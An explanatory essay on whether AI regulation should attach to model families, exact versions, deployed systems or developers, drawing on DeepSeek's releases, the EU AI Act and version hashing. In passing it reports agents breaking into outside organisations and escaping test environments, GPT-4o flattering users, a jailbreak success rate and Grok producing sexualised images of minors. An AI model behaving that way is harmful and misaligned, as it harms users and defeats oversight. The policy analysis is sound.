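# What AI oversight should attach to: model families, exact versions, deployed systems or developers

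## What an AI model's name can refer to

AI oversight is how governments, independent testers and courts check what companies do with artificial intelligence and decide who is responsible when it causes harm. Much of it concerns large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting what comes next, and the products that companies make from them. A regulator who licenses such a product, a tester who evaluates it and a hospital that reports a fault in it all have to name the thing they mean. The product's name is often a poor choice, because a company can replace the software without changing the name, or offer the same software under several names.

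Some laws and proposals attach duties to a whole family of models, while others attach them to one exact version, the complete system that people use, or the company that develops the model. The disagreement stems largely from how companies build and deploy models.

### From a training run to a product

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and keeps a dated log of its releases, so outsiders can follow its models from one stage to the next. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them.

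In pre-training, the first stage, engineers have the network predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. For V3, that text came from web pages and e-books, according to a company statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the text at 14.8 trillion tokens and the whole training at 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so pre-training must have taken about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. The later stages took little compute by comparison, which is one reason developers can release new versions so often.

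Engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint. The checkpoint at the end of pre-training is the base model, which can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into a more reliable one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's report on a later model, describes the stages. DeepSeek's engineers made a specialist model for each domain by fine-tuning the same base checkpoint, or training it further, on material from that domain. They then trained the final model on data the specialists produced, a technique called distillation. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning followed, in which better answers are rewarded. The process produced two finished models, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale.

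A model family is all the versions that a company sells under one product line, or all those that descend from one large pre-training run. On V3.1's model card, DeepSeek traces the model back to the original V3 base checkpoint. Engineers trained that checkpoint on a further 839 billion tokens, about 6% of the original amount of text, so that it could handle longer documents, and then post-trained the result. The *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus Overview* from the chip company NVIDIA lists the next release, V3.1-Terminus, as "an updated checkpoint of the DeepSeek-V3 family".

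A snapshot is a version of a model that the developer releases under its own fixed identifier. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for instance, is the snapshot of 24 March 2025. Other companies' software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API) by sending a request that includes the model's name. That name may be an alias, a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose after release, quotes Anthropic's statement that its aliases "update over time" and Google's that its alias always leads to the latest stable model. A name without a date is not necessarily an alias, since Anthropic's recent fixed identifiers carry no date.

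Most people use AI models through a chatbot on the provider's own app or website, not through an API, and at best know the model by its family name.

### Ten releases under one name

DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten releases under the API name deepseek-chat in the nineteen months from May 2024 to December 2025.

| Date | What deepseek-chat led to | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on a test of following instructions up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
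| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55% to 71% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat model with a separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Gains in mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Move to V3, with the API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a harder mathematics test up from 39.6% to 59.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode; deepseek-chat gives the non-thinking one |
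| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English; better coding and search agents |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | New version name only |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | New version name only |

A customer who wrote deepseek-chat into a program in May 2024 and never changed that line was using a model from a different family by the end of 2025. Releases came between a week and about five months apart.

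DeepSeek's public log gives a named version and date for all ten releases, so none of them was a silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall define as a change in behaviour that the provider makes without public disclosure tying it to a named version and date. Without a date, however, the name deepseek-chat does not identify a particular model.

Two names can also refer to the same weights. From August 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both referred to the V3.1 weights and differed only in whether the model's thinking mode was on. DeepSeek announced at the launch that chatbot users could switch modes with a button. Technically, the modes differ only by a small change in the chat template, the fixed text that the serving software puts around a user's question, but this had a large effect. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 49.8% for V3.1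 without thinking and 88.4% with it.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to the non-thinking mode of a newer model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. An edition of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* from later that summer omits the name and lists an exact version beside each remaining one. Those newer names contain a version number, but DeepSeek has also changed which models they refer to. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview in April, to the snapshot V4-Flash-0731 from the end of July, and to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, from September.

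### The layers that can change

Replacing the weights is only one way of changing a service. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into three layers.

The model layer consists of the weights. Providers change them through post-training, distillation or quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory and computation. DeepSeek says the V4-Flash update of July 2026 changed only the post-training and kept the same architecture and size.

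The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), filters that screen inputs and outputs, retrieval of outside documents, tools such as web search, routing (the choice of which model handles a request), and the amount of computation the service spends on each answer. Since August 2026, DeepSeek's customers have been able to set that amount to low, high or max for its V4 models. In November 2026, DeepSeek also gave API customers several functions already built into its app, including a safety check of the model's inputs and outputs that customers have to switch on. Two companies that call the same snapshot on the same day can therefore get different results, with one receiving a refusal and the other an answer.

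The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the model. DeepSeek's July 2026 update changed the V4-Flash API but not the app or website. Other companies add their own surfaces when they host a model. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1* page lists that model as deepseek-v3.1-maas and gives a limit of 163,840 tokens on the text it can consider at once, while DeepSeek's own API launched with a limit of 128K.

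The deployed system is the combination of weights, prompt, filters, tools, routing and serving software that users encounter. A configuration is the exact state of every part at one moment. Outsiders can seldom establish it, because providers rarely publish their system prompts, filters or routing rules. Abraham and Bucknall had to leave those out of their measurements for that reason.

### What licences, evaluations and incident reports need from a name

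Here, a licence means a public authority's permission to release something, not a copyright permission such as the MIT License on V3.1's weights. Suppose a regulator had required a licence for deepseek-chat in May 2024. Licensing the alias would have allowed nine further releases after one review. Licensing the exact snapshot would have required DeepSeek to apply again for V3.1-Terminus, an update that DeepSeek said kept the model's capabilities and fixed problems users had reported. Licensing only the weights would have let DeepSeek remove any filter.

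An evaluation covers only what was tested. On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published results for the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI named its versions properly, but DeepSeek had moved the name deepseek-chat to V3.2-Exp the day before, so a reader who looked up V3.1's results and then called deepseek-chat through the API got a model two releases newer. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the testers had also run the weights on their own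 machines instead of calling DeepSeek's service. That is the right test for a company that downloads the weights, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's app, where other components work alongside the model.

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its score depends on the test set-up. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, used the developer's recommended system prompt and settings. It says its results on one software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in system prompt, supporting software and token budget. In August, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro under the same API name.

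An incident report that gives a model's name and the date may not identify which version failed. On 5 October 2025, for example, most requests for deepseek-chat went to V3.2-Exp, but DeepSeek was keeping V3.1-Terminus available for comparison under the same name, at a second address, until 15 October. The sample code in DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* requests deepseek-chat and gets back the identifier deepseek-v3.1-terminus. An investigator would need that returned identifier, or the address, to tell which version had failed.

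The source of a problem with an AI product is often outside the model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that any such model can write sexual content, but the court focused on what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the way they had set the safety constraints. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, a deployed service, partly because of the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures and user controls, but did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from what the model had learned.

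### "AI model" and "AI system" in law

Sun and colleagues looked for legal definitions by screening 896 academic papers, of which they kept 37, and reading more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting.

Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had adapted its scheme from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In 2022 the OECD described an AI model as a representation of a system's surroundings, but in 2024 it described one as the core component that draws inferences from inputs. It also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately does not address liability. European legislators nonetheless aligned their own definition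 with it in a law meant to assign duties.

That law, the EU AI Act of 2024, places separate obligations on providers of high-risk AI systems and on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines a general-purpose AI model as an "AI model" that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as reproduced in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025). The Act never defines "AI model". Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to the conference abstract of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, the missing definition makes it unclear when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations.

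Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model be defined as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the weights and any small trained add-ons that adjust them are part of the model. The system prompt, the retrieval database and the setting that controls randomness are outside it. Filters are a borderline case, because some contain trained parameters and some are plain rules. Companies do not follow any such distinction. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product, while OpenAI has called its equivalent documents "system cards" since GPT-4.

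The test is easy to apply, and it helps where different companies supply the model and the product, as with AlienChat. But it classifies a thing by what it consists of, which can be a poor guide to how it behaves. V3.1 counts as one model even though its two modes score 39 percentage points apart on the same mathematics test. The definition also does not settle when changing the weights creates a new model and when it only updates the old one, a question that Sun and colleagues leave open.

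### Four candidates

A regulator could attach duties to the model family, so that one set of obligations covers every version from the same large pre-training run. The European Commission's broad reading of "model" comes close to this. A regulator could instead attach duties to the exact version and require the provider to identify and assess each released snapshot separately. Duties attached to the deployed system would also cover the prompts, filters, tools and routing that shape what users get. Or the law could bind the developer and regulate how it manages risk across everything it builds, whatever the products are called.

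## The case for attaching duties to the model family

The argument for regulating a whole model family starts with pre-training, when a network learns language, facts and much of its skill at programming and mathematics. Later stages mostly bring out and direct these abilities. DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with this, since pre-training took about 96% of the computation. If a base model has learned enough chemistry to help someone make a weapon, every chatbot built on it inherits that knowledge, and a regulator who has studied the base model already knows about the danger.

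Training runs are also easier to count than releases, since new snapshots can come out within a week of each other. A developer has to plan a large run and reserve chips for it, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists.

Attaching duties to the family would also reduce the regulator's workload. DeepSeek put ten releases behind one API name in nineteen months, or about six a year. If each release needed its own file, ten companies working at that pace would send a regulator about sixty files a year for their main chat models alone. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With one file per family, a team of that size could read each file properly and see how a model had changed from version to version.

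The claim about pre-training is the weakest part of this case. DeepSeek reported that V3-0324 scored about 20 percentage points higher than V3 on one hard mathematics test, although the two share a base model. Post-training is also growing relative to pre-training. DeepSeek put its budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training for V3.2, up from about 4% for V3. A family rule therefore needs a second rule that requires a new review when later work changes the model, and EU regulation has both.

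### What counts as one model in the EU

The AI Act does not define "AI model", and the European Commission attempted to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission approved the text in July 2025 and formally adopted it in November, with different paragraph numbers. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

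A provider first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which training computation is counted) and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The rule has exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model trained with less computation than the threshold still qualifies if it proves competent at a wide range of tasks.

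The provider then needs to know where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission concedes that distillation, quantization and the merging of weights make the boundary hard to draw, and responds by reading "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Everything the provider does to the model after that, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. Other companies that modify the model face a separate test, based on whether they used more than a third of the original computation. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that further development by the original provider never creates a new model.

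Under this rule, DeepSeek's ten releases named deepseek-chat are only two models, V2 and V3, provided that V2.5, which merged V2 with a separate coding model, counts as a continuation of V2. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also started from the V3 base checkpoint. R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which CAISI evaluated as three models, are a single model under the Commission's reading.

The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm to public health, safety, security or society across the EU that is specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Because the count is cumulative, a provider whose model starts below the threshold has to keep counting through every later round of training.

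The duty to notify can arise before training has finished. Providers should estimate total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, they must tell the Commission without delay and within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. A provider may argue in the same notification that its model is not among the most advanced, and may support this with forecast benchmark scores. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

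The Commission chose computation because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It calls the measure "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and DeepSeek-V3 shows why. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The usual estimate for language models is six operations per active parameter per token:

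6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The extra 839 billion tokens for V3.1 bring the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, which is far above the first threshold but only about a third of the second. On this estimate, the V3 family is not presumed to pose systemic risk, although it includes R1-0528, which CAISI found easy to jailbreak. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

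### How one file keeps up with many versions

One objection to a broad definition of "model" is that a provider could have one version assessed and then sell something quite different under the same file. The answer is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, though signing is not conclusive proof. Providers that do not sign have to show compliance in another way.

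Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report before they release a model. They must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including how much safety margin they have allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They also describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, and include the system prompt. A single report therefore contains a lot of information about individual versions and some about the system around them.

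Measure 7.6 governs what happens next. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
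- People are using the model, or building it into AI systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the provider learns of a problem from outside, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But when a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must complete the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that still hold.

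A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. Each updated report includes a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed, with the report's own version number and a date. Readers have to look in the description of versions to find which model snapshot prompted the update.

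Measure 7.7 sets deadlines for delivering these reports but allows extensions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have access to the first report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider must deliver an update within five business days of its own managers approving it. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, either deadline can be extended by up to 15 business days, as long as the provider sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp one week after V3.1-Terminus. A signatory releasing models that quickly could replace a version before the AI Office had seen the full report on it.

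The provider also does not need the AI Office's approval at this stage. It decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable and then proceeds. The public may not see the result, since signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's glossary departs from a pure family rule. Under its definition, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and "model" means whichever versions the context requires. For risk assessment, that means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. A developer may keep for internal testing a version that never refuses requests, and a rule limited to released snapshots could miss it. When the Code compares one model with another, "model" means a single version.

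### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Signatories can avoid some of the work for a model that poses no more risk than one already assessed. They compare it with a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison and have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

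The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the provider knows of no difference in architecture, tools, safeguards or anything else that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse. If the provider has little information about the reference model, it must allow a wider safety margin.

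A model that qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified is exempt from the six-month update. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report, or give independent evaluators free access to study a risk for which the model qualifies. This is sensible for a cheaper, weaker model from the same family, such as a quantized version of one the provider has already tested at length. Outside researchers' limited time is better spent on the most capable version.

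The exemption is riskier for a long series of upgrades. A provider could compare each release with the one before, find only a minor gain each time, and end up with a model much more capable than the first. The definition of a reference model does not appear to prevent this, provided each model in the series has had its own full assessment. Measure 7.6 is less vulnerable to gradual drift because its test is whether the original justification still holds, and many small changes can together undermine that justification.

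Another problem is that models already on sale when the Code appeared can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's assessment, so a later model can be "similarly safe" to one that nobody has examined to the same standard.

### Who decides what is "material"

Most of this process depends on the word "materially", which the provider is the first to apply. The provider writes the justification, lists the conditions under which it would fail, and then judges whether a change has undermined it.

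DeepSeek's releases show how much room for judgment that leaves. Suppose that the V3 family had systemic risk and that DeepSeek had signed the Code. V3.1's thinking mode raised its mathematics score by almost 39 percentage points, partly by spending more computation on each answer. The Code lists more computation per answer as an example of a material change, so an update would be hard to avoid. The case for updating is less clear with V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek presented it as a repair but also reported better coding agents, which could matter for cyberattacks. The change log for V3.2-Exp gave only a new version name, so an outsider could not tell from it whether an update was due.

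Even a provider that accepts its model has become much better at mathematics could argue that this made no difference to the risk of biological weapons, or that the safety margin in the original report was wide enough to cover the improvement. Sometimes the provider will be right. A provider that tests a model rigorously at the start, assuming that users will add tools and train it further, has earned some freedom to make changes later. But a provider that set its margin by guesswork could make the same argument.

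Some parts of the Code leave less to judgement. The exception from the six-month update for unchanged models applies only if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", without the word "materially". A provider that has changed any of these in a leading model must therefore report again after six months unless another exception applies. But a provider can release several versions in that time. DeepSeek released V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2 between 21 August and 1 December 2025, and one report could have covered all four if DeepSeek had judged the changes in the later three immaterial.

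The conditions that the provider lists in advance are potentially the strongest check. If the provider writes that its conclusion fails once the model passes a given score on a named test of hacking skill, anyone with access to the report and the model can check whether it has. If the provider refers only to "significant improvements in cyber capability", people will have to argue again at each release about whether the conclusion still holds. Under the Code, the conditions should be reasonably foreseeable but don't have to be measurable, so the AI Office would have to press for precision when it reads the first report.

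### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to challenge a provider's judgement since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August and sets out how providers must give the Commission's evaluators access to their models.

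It used the first of these powers on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news outlet Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

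These questions are about a provider's practices, and none of those made public is about whether a particular update was material. Measure 7.6 has not yet been tested publicly.

A harder case arose that summer when AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

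The lifecycle rule could greatly affect whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On the Commission's reading, an unreleased checkpoint from a family already on sale in the EU is the same model as the one on sale, so the exclusion is hard to invoke. A checkpoint from a new pre-training run has no such link, so its developer has a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. A rule limited to released versions would give the Commission a weaker basis for applying the Act to either checkpoint.

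A broad definition of "model" is less helpful when the Commission wants to remove one from the market. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. Taken literally, recalling a "model" as the guidelines define it would remove every version descended from the training run, including those without the fault, so a narrower order would have to name the versions it covers.

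### Registries and licences for training runs

The EU's notification duty resembles a registry, and the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Two American proposals from 2023 would have gone further. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that governments should require developers to register their large models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The following month, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

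A registry is easier for an authority to run than a system of training licences. To run a registry, the authority needs only a reliable record of who is training what, and it can use an estimate of computation to decide who must register. To license training, it would have to judge a model that nobody can yet test, relying on the developer's security, its record with earlier models and forecasts of the new model's capabilities. It would then have little say over post-training unless the licence came with later checkpoints. But a licence would give the authority a chance to stop a dangerous run before there are any weights to steal.

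Neither idea had become federal law in the United States by late 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a bill that senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable standards, and would introduce penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills mentions no licence for training runs, and as of 8 October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. A discussion draft in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate deployment and use. It would probably override a state licence for training runs, but a state rule about what a chatbot may tell its users could survive.

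## The case for attaching duties to the exact version

An order to recall one faulty version of a model would have to identify that version in a way the provider, its customers and a court could all check. The case for version-based duties starts from this need for checkable identification, which also applies to licences, test results and incident reports.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that security researchers solved this problem long ago for ordinary software. An entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives the affected versions of a program, so anyone who runs the program can check whether theirs is one of them. This check does not itself make the program safer, but users of a hosted AI model cannot even make it from the model's name.

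### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis begin with the link between a name and a thing. Let I be the set of possible identifiers and S the set of possible configurations. A resolution is a rule that leads from an identifier to a configuration, or to nothing, which they write as ⊥:

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

Whether a name is reliable depends on where and when people will use it. Ristea and Mavroudis call this the context, C, which can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination. If r(i; c) is the configuration that identifier i leads to in circumstance c, then i has referential stability over C when it leads to the same configuration s every time:

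stable(r, i, C) means that r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A name can be stable for an afternoon and unstable over a year. A safety claim about the system named i, intended for use in context C, is bound if

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

The second condition is necessary because a name that never leads to any system also counts as stable. A claim that does not meet the conditions is unbound. It may be true of the system someone tested, but later readers cannot use the name to find that system.

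Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on Monday and finds that it refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The provider then rewrites the system prompt on Tuesday and replaces a filter on Thursday.

r(Helper; Monday) = s₁

r(Helper; Friday) = s₂

The auditor's claim is bound if the context is only Monday, but unbound if it runs from Monday to Friday. The auditor has made no mistake, and s₂ may be safer than s₁. But if a second team measures 90% on Friday, the first result may have been wrong, the second team may have tested differently, or the service may have changed. A reader who knows only that both teams tested Helper can't tell which explanation is correct.

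If the auditor had instead recorded an identifier for the exact configuration, that identifier would still refer to s₁ on Friday. The second team would see that Friday's service had a different identifier, so Monday's audit had not covered it. They would still not know whether the new configuration was safe.

This works only if the provider keeps a copy of s₁. Once the provider deletes it, the identifier returns ⊥ and the claim is unbound again. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) raises a similar problem with retired commercial models, since nobody can replicate research on a model the company has withdrawn. So a duty to identify versions would need to come with a duty to archive them, at least for as long as someone might rely on the results.

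In April 2025, ChatGPT had a week much like Helper's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, rolled out on Friday 25 April, that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse it on the Monday. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it earlier that week could not tell from the name whether their findings still held. Uncertainty about versions can also affect enforcement. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

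### Building an identifier from hashes

Providers already offer part of what a version rule would need. All nine that Abraham and Bucknall studied have dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, though only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common defects in software that uses language models, includes calling a model by its alias alone. But each company chooses its own naming scheme and can change it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, needed to order 23 model versions by release, and found dates in OpenAI's identifiers up to GPT-5.5 but code names in those for GPT-5.6. A dated name also depends on the provider's promise not to change the model, and it doesn't cover the prompts and filters around the weights.

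A content hash can identify an exact version without relying on anyone's promise. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to make a second file with a matching string, so two people can check that they have identical files by comparing 64 characters over the phone.

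Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, has both kinds of name. A branch is a name that moves to newer versions, much like an alias. A tag is meant to stay on one version, like a dated snapshot, but someone can move it. A commit is one saved version, and its identifier is a hash of its contents, so it cannot refer to any other version. Nakajima and Mizuno identify one of Meta's open models this way, listing it as Muse-Glimmer-30B@a4e59da5, where the characters after the @ are a shortened commit hash.

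Publishers can also sign a model's files, using a standard described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher lists all the files in a release, including the weights and configuration files, with a hash for each, and signs the whole list. A user can then check who published the model and whether anyone has altered it since. NVIDIA already signs model versions this way.

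A regulator could extend this list to the parts of a running service. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end, a composite identifier for the whole configuration would be:

ID = H( H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(filters) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(settings) )

The provider would record the five separate hashes as well, so that an investigator could see which part had changed. Helper's record might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

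| Part | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| System prompt | a90b | 44d2 |
| Filters | 03fe | e617 |
| Tools | b25a | b25a |
| Settings | 5d08 | 5d08 |
| Whole configuration | 91af | c3b0 |

Researchers studying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) have proposed parts of this scheme. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, pair a model with a hash of its weights and a configured agent with a hash of its system prompt. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a digital identity document that contains a hash of the model's parameters and software version and, optionally, a list of the components it depends on.

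Even a complete identifier would not determine what the system writes. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A search tool also brings in web pages that change by the hour. The provider can hash the tool's code but not the pages it will retrieve, so investigators would also need logs of those pages.

### Sixty identifiers a year

A provider that changes each of the five parts once a month, on different days, creates 60 new configurations a year. Bundling the changes into one monthly release would cut that to 12. Without bundling, ten such companies would create 600 identifiers a year, ten times the number of files in the earlier estimate based on DeepSeek's releases.

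A provider can also run several configurations at once. Companies often use A/B testing, in which they give different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare the results. If a provider tests two system prompts, two filters and two search tools, and assigns each independently, users will encounter eight configurations (2 × 2 × 2) under the same name on the same day.

The European Union's 36-person evaluation unit could not review 600 configurations a year, but the regulator could require an identifier for every configuration and a full evaluation only for some. A program can compute the hashes and add them to a log whenever the provider deploys a change. Git also records a hash for every commit, and nobody expects each commit to get a security audit.

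*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by the non-profit The Future Society, recommends this division. The researchers examined 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. They want providers to document all changes in a standard form, and to assess risks comprehensively when an update expands a model's capabilities, adds features or takes the model to a new platform. Minor improvements could have a simplified assessment or none.

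Their figures suggest that this would still be a lot of work. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for reasons much like those that would require a comprehensive assessment. If that share applied to the 60 changes above, one provider would have to do about 37 comprehensive assessments each year. The number of identifiers is manageable, but how many reviews this approach saves depends on where the regulator sets the threshold, and this one seems too low.

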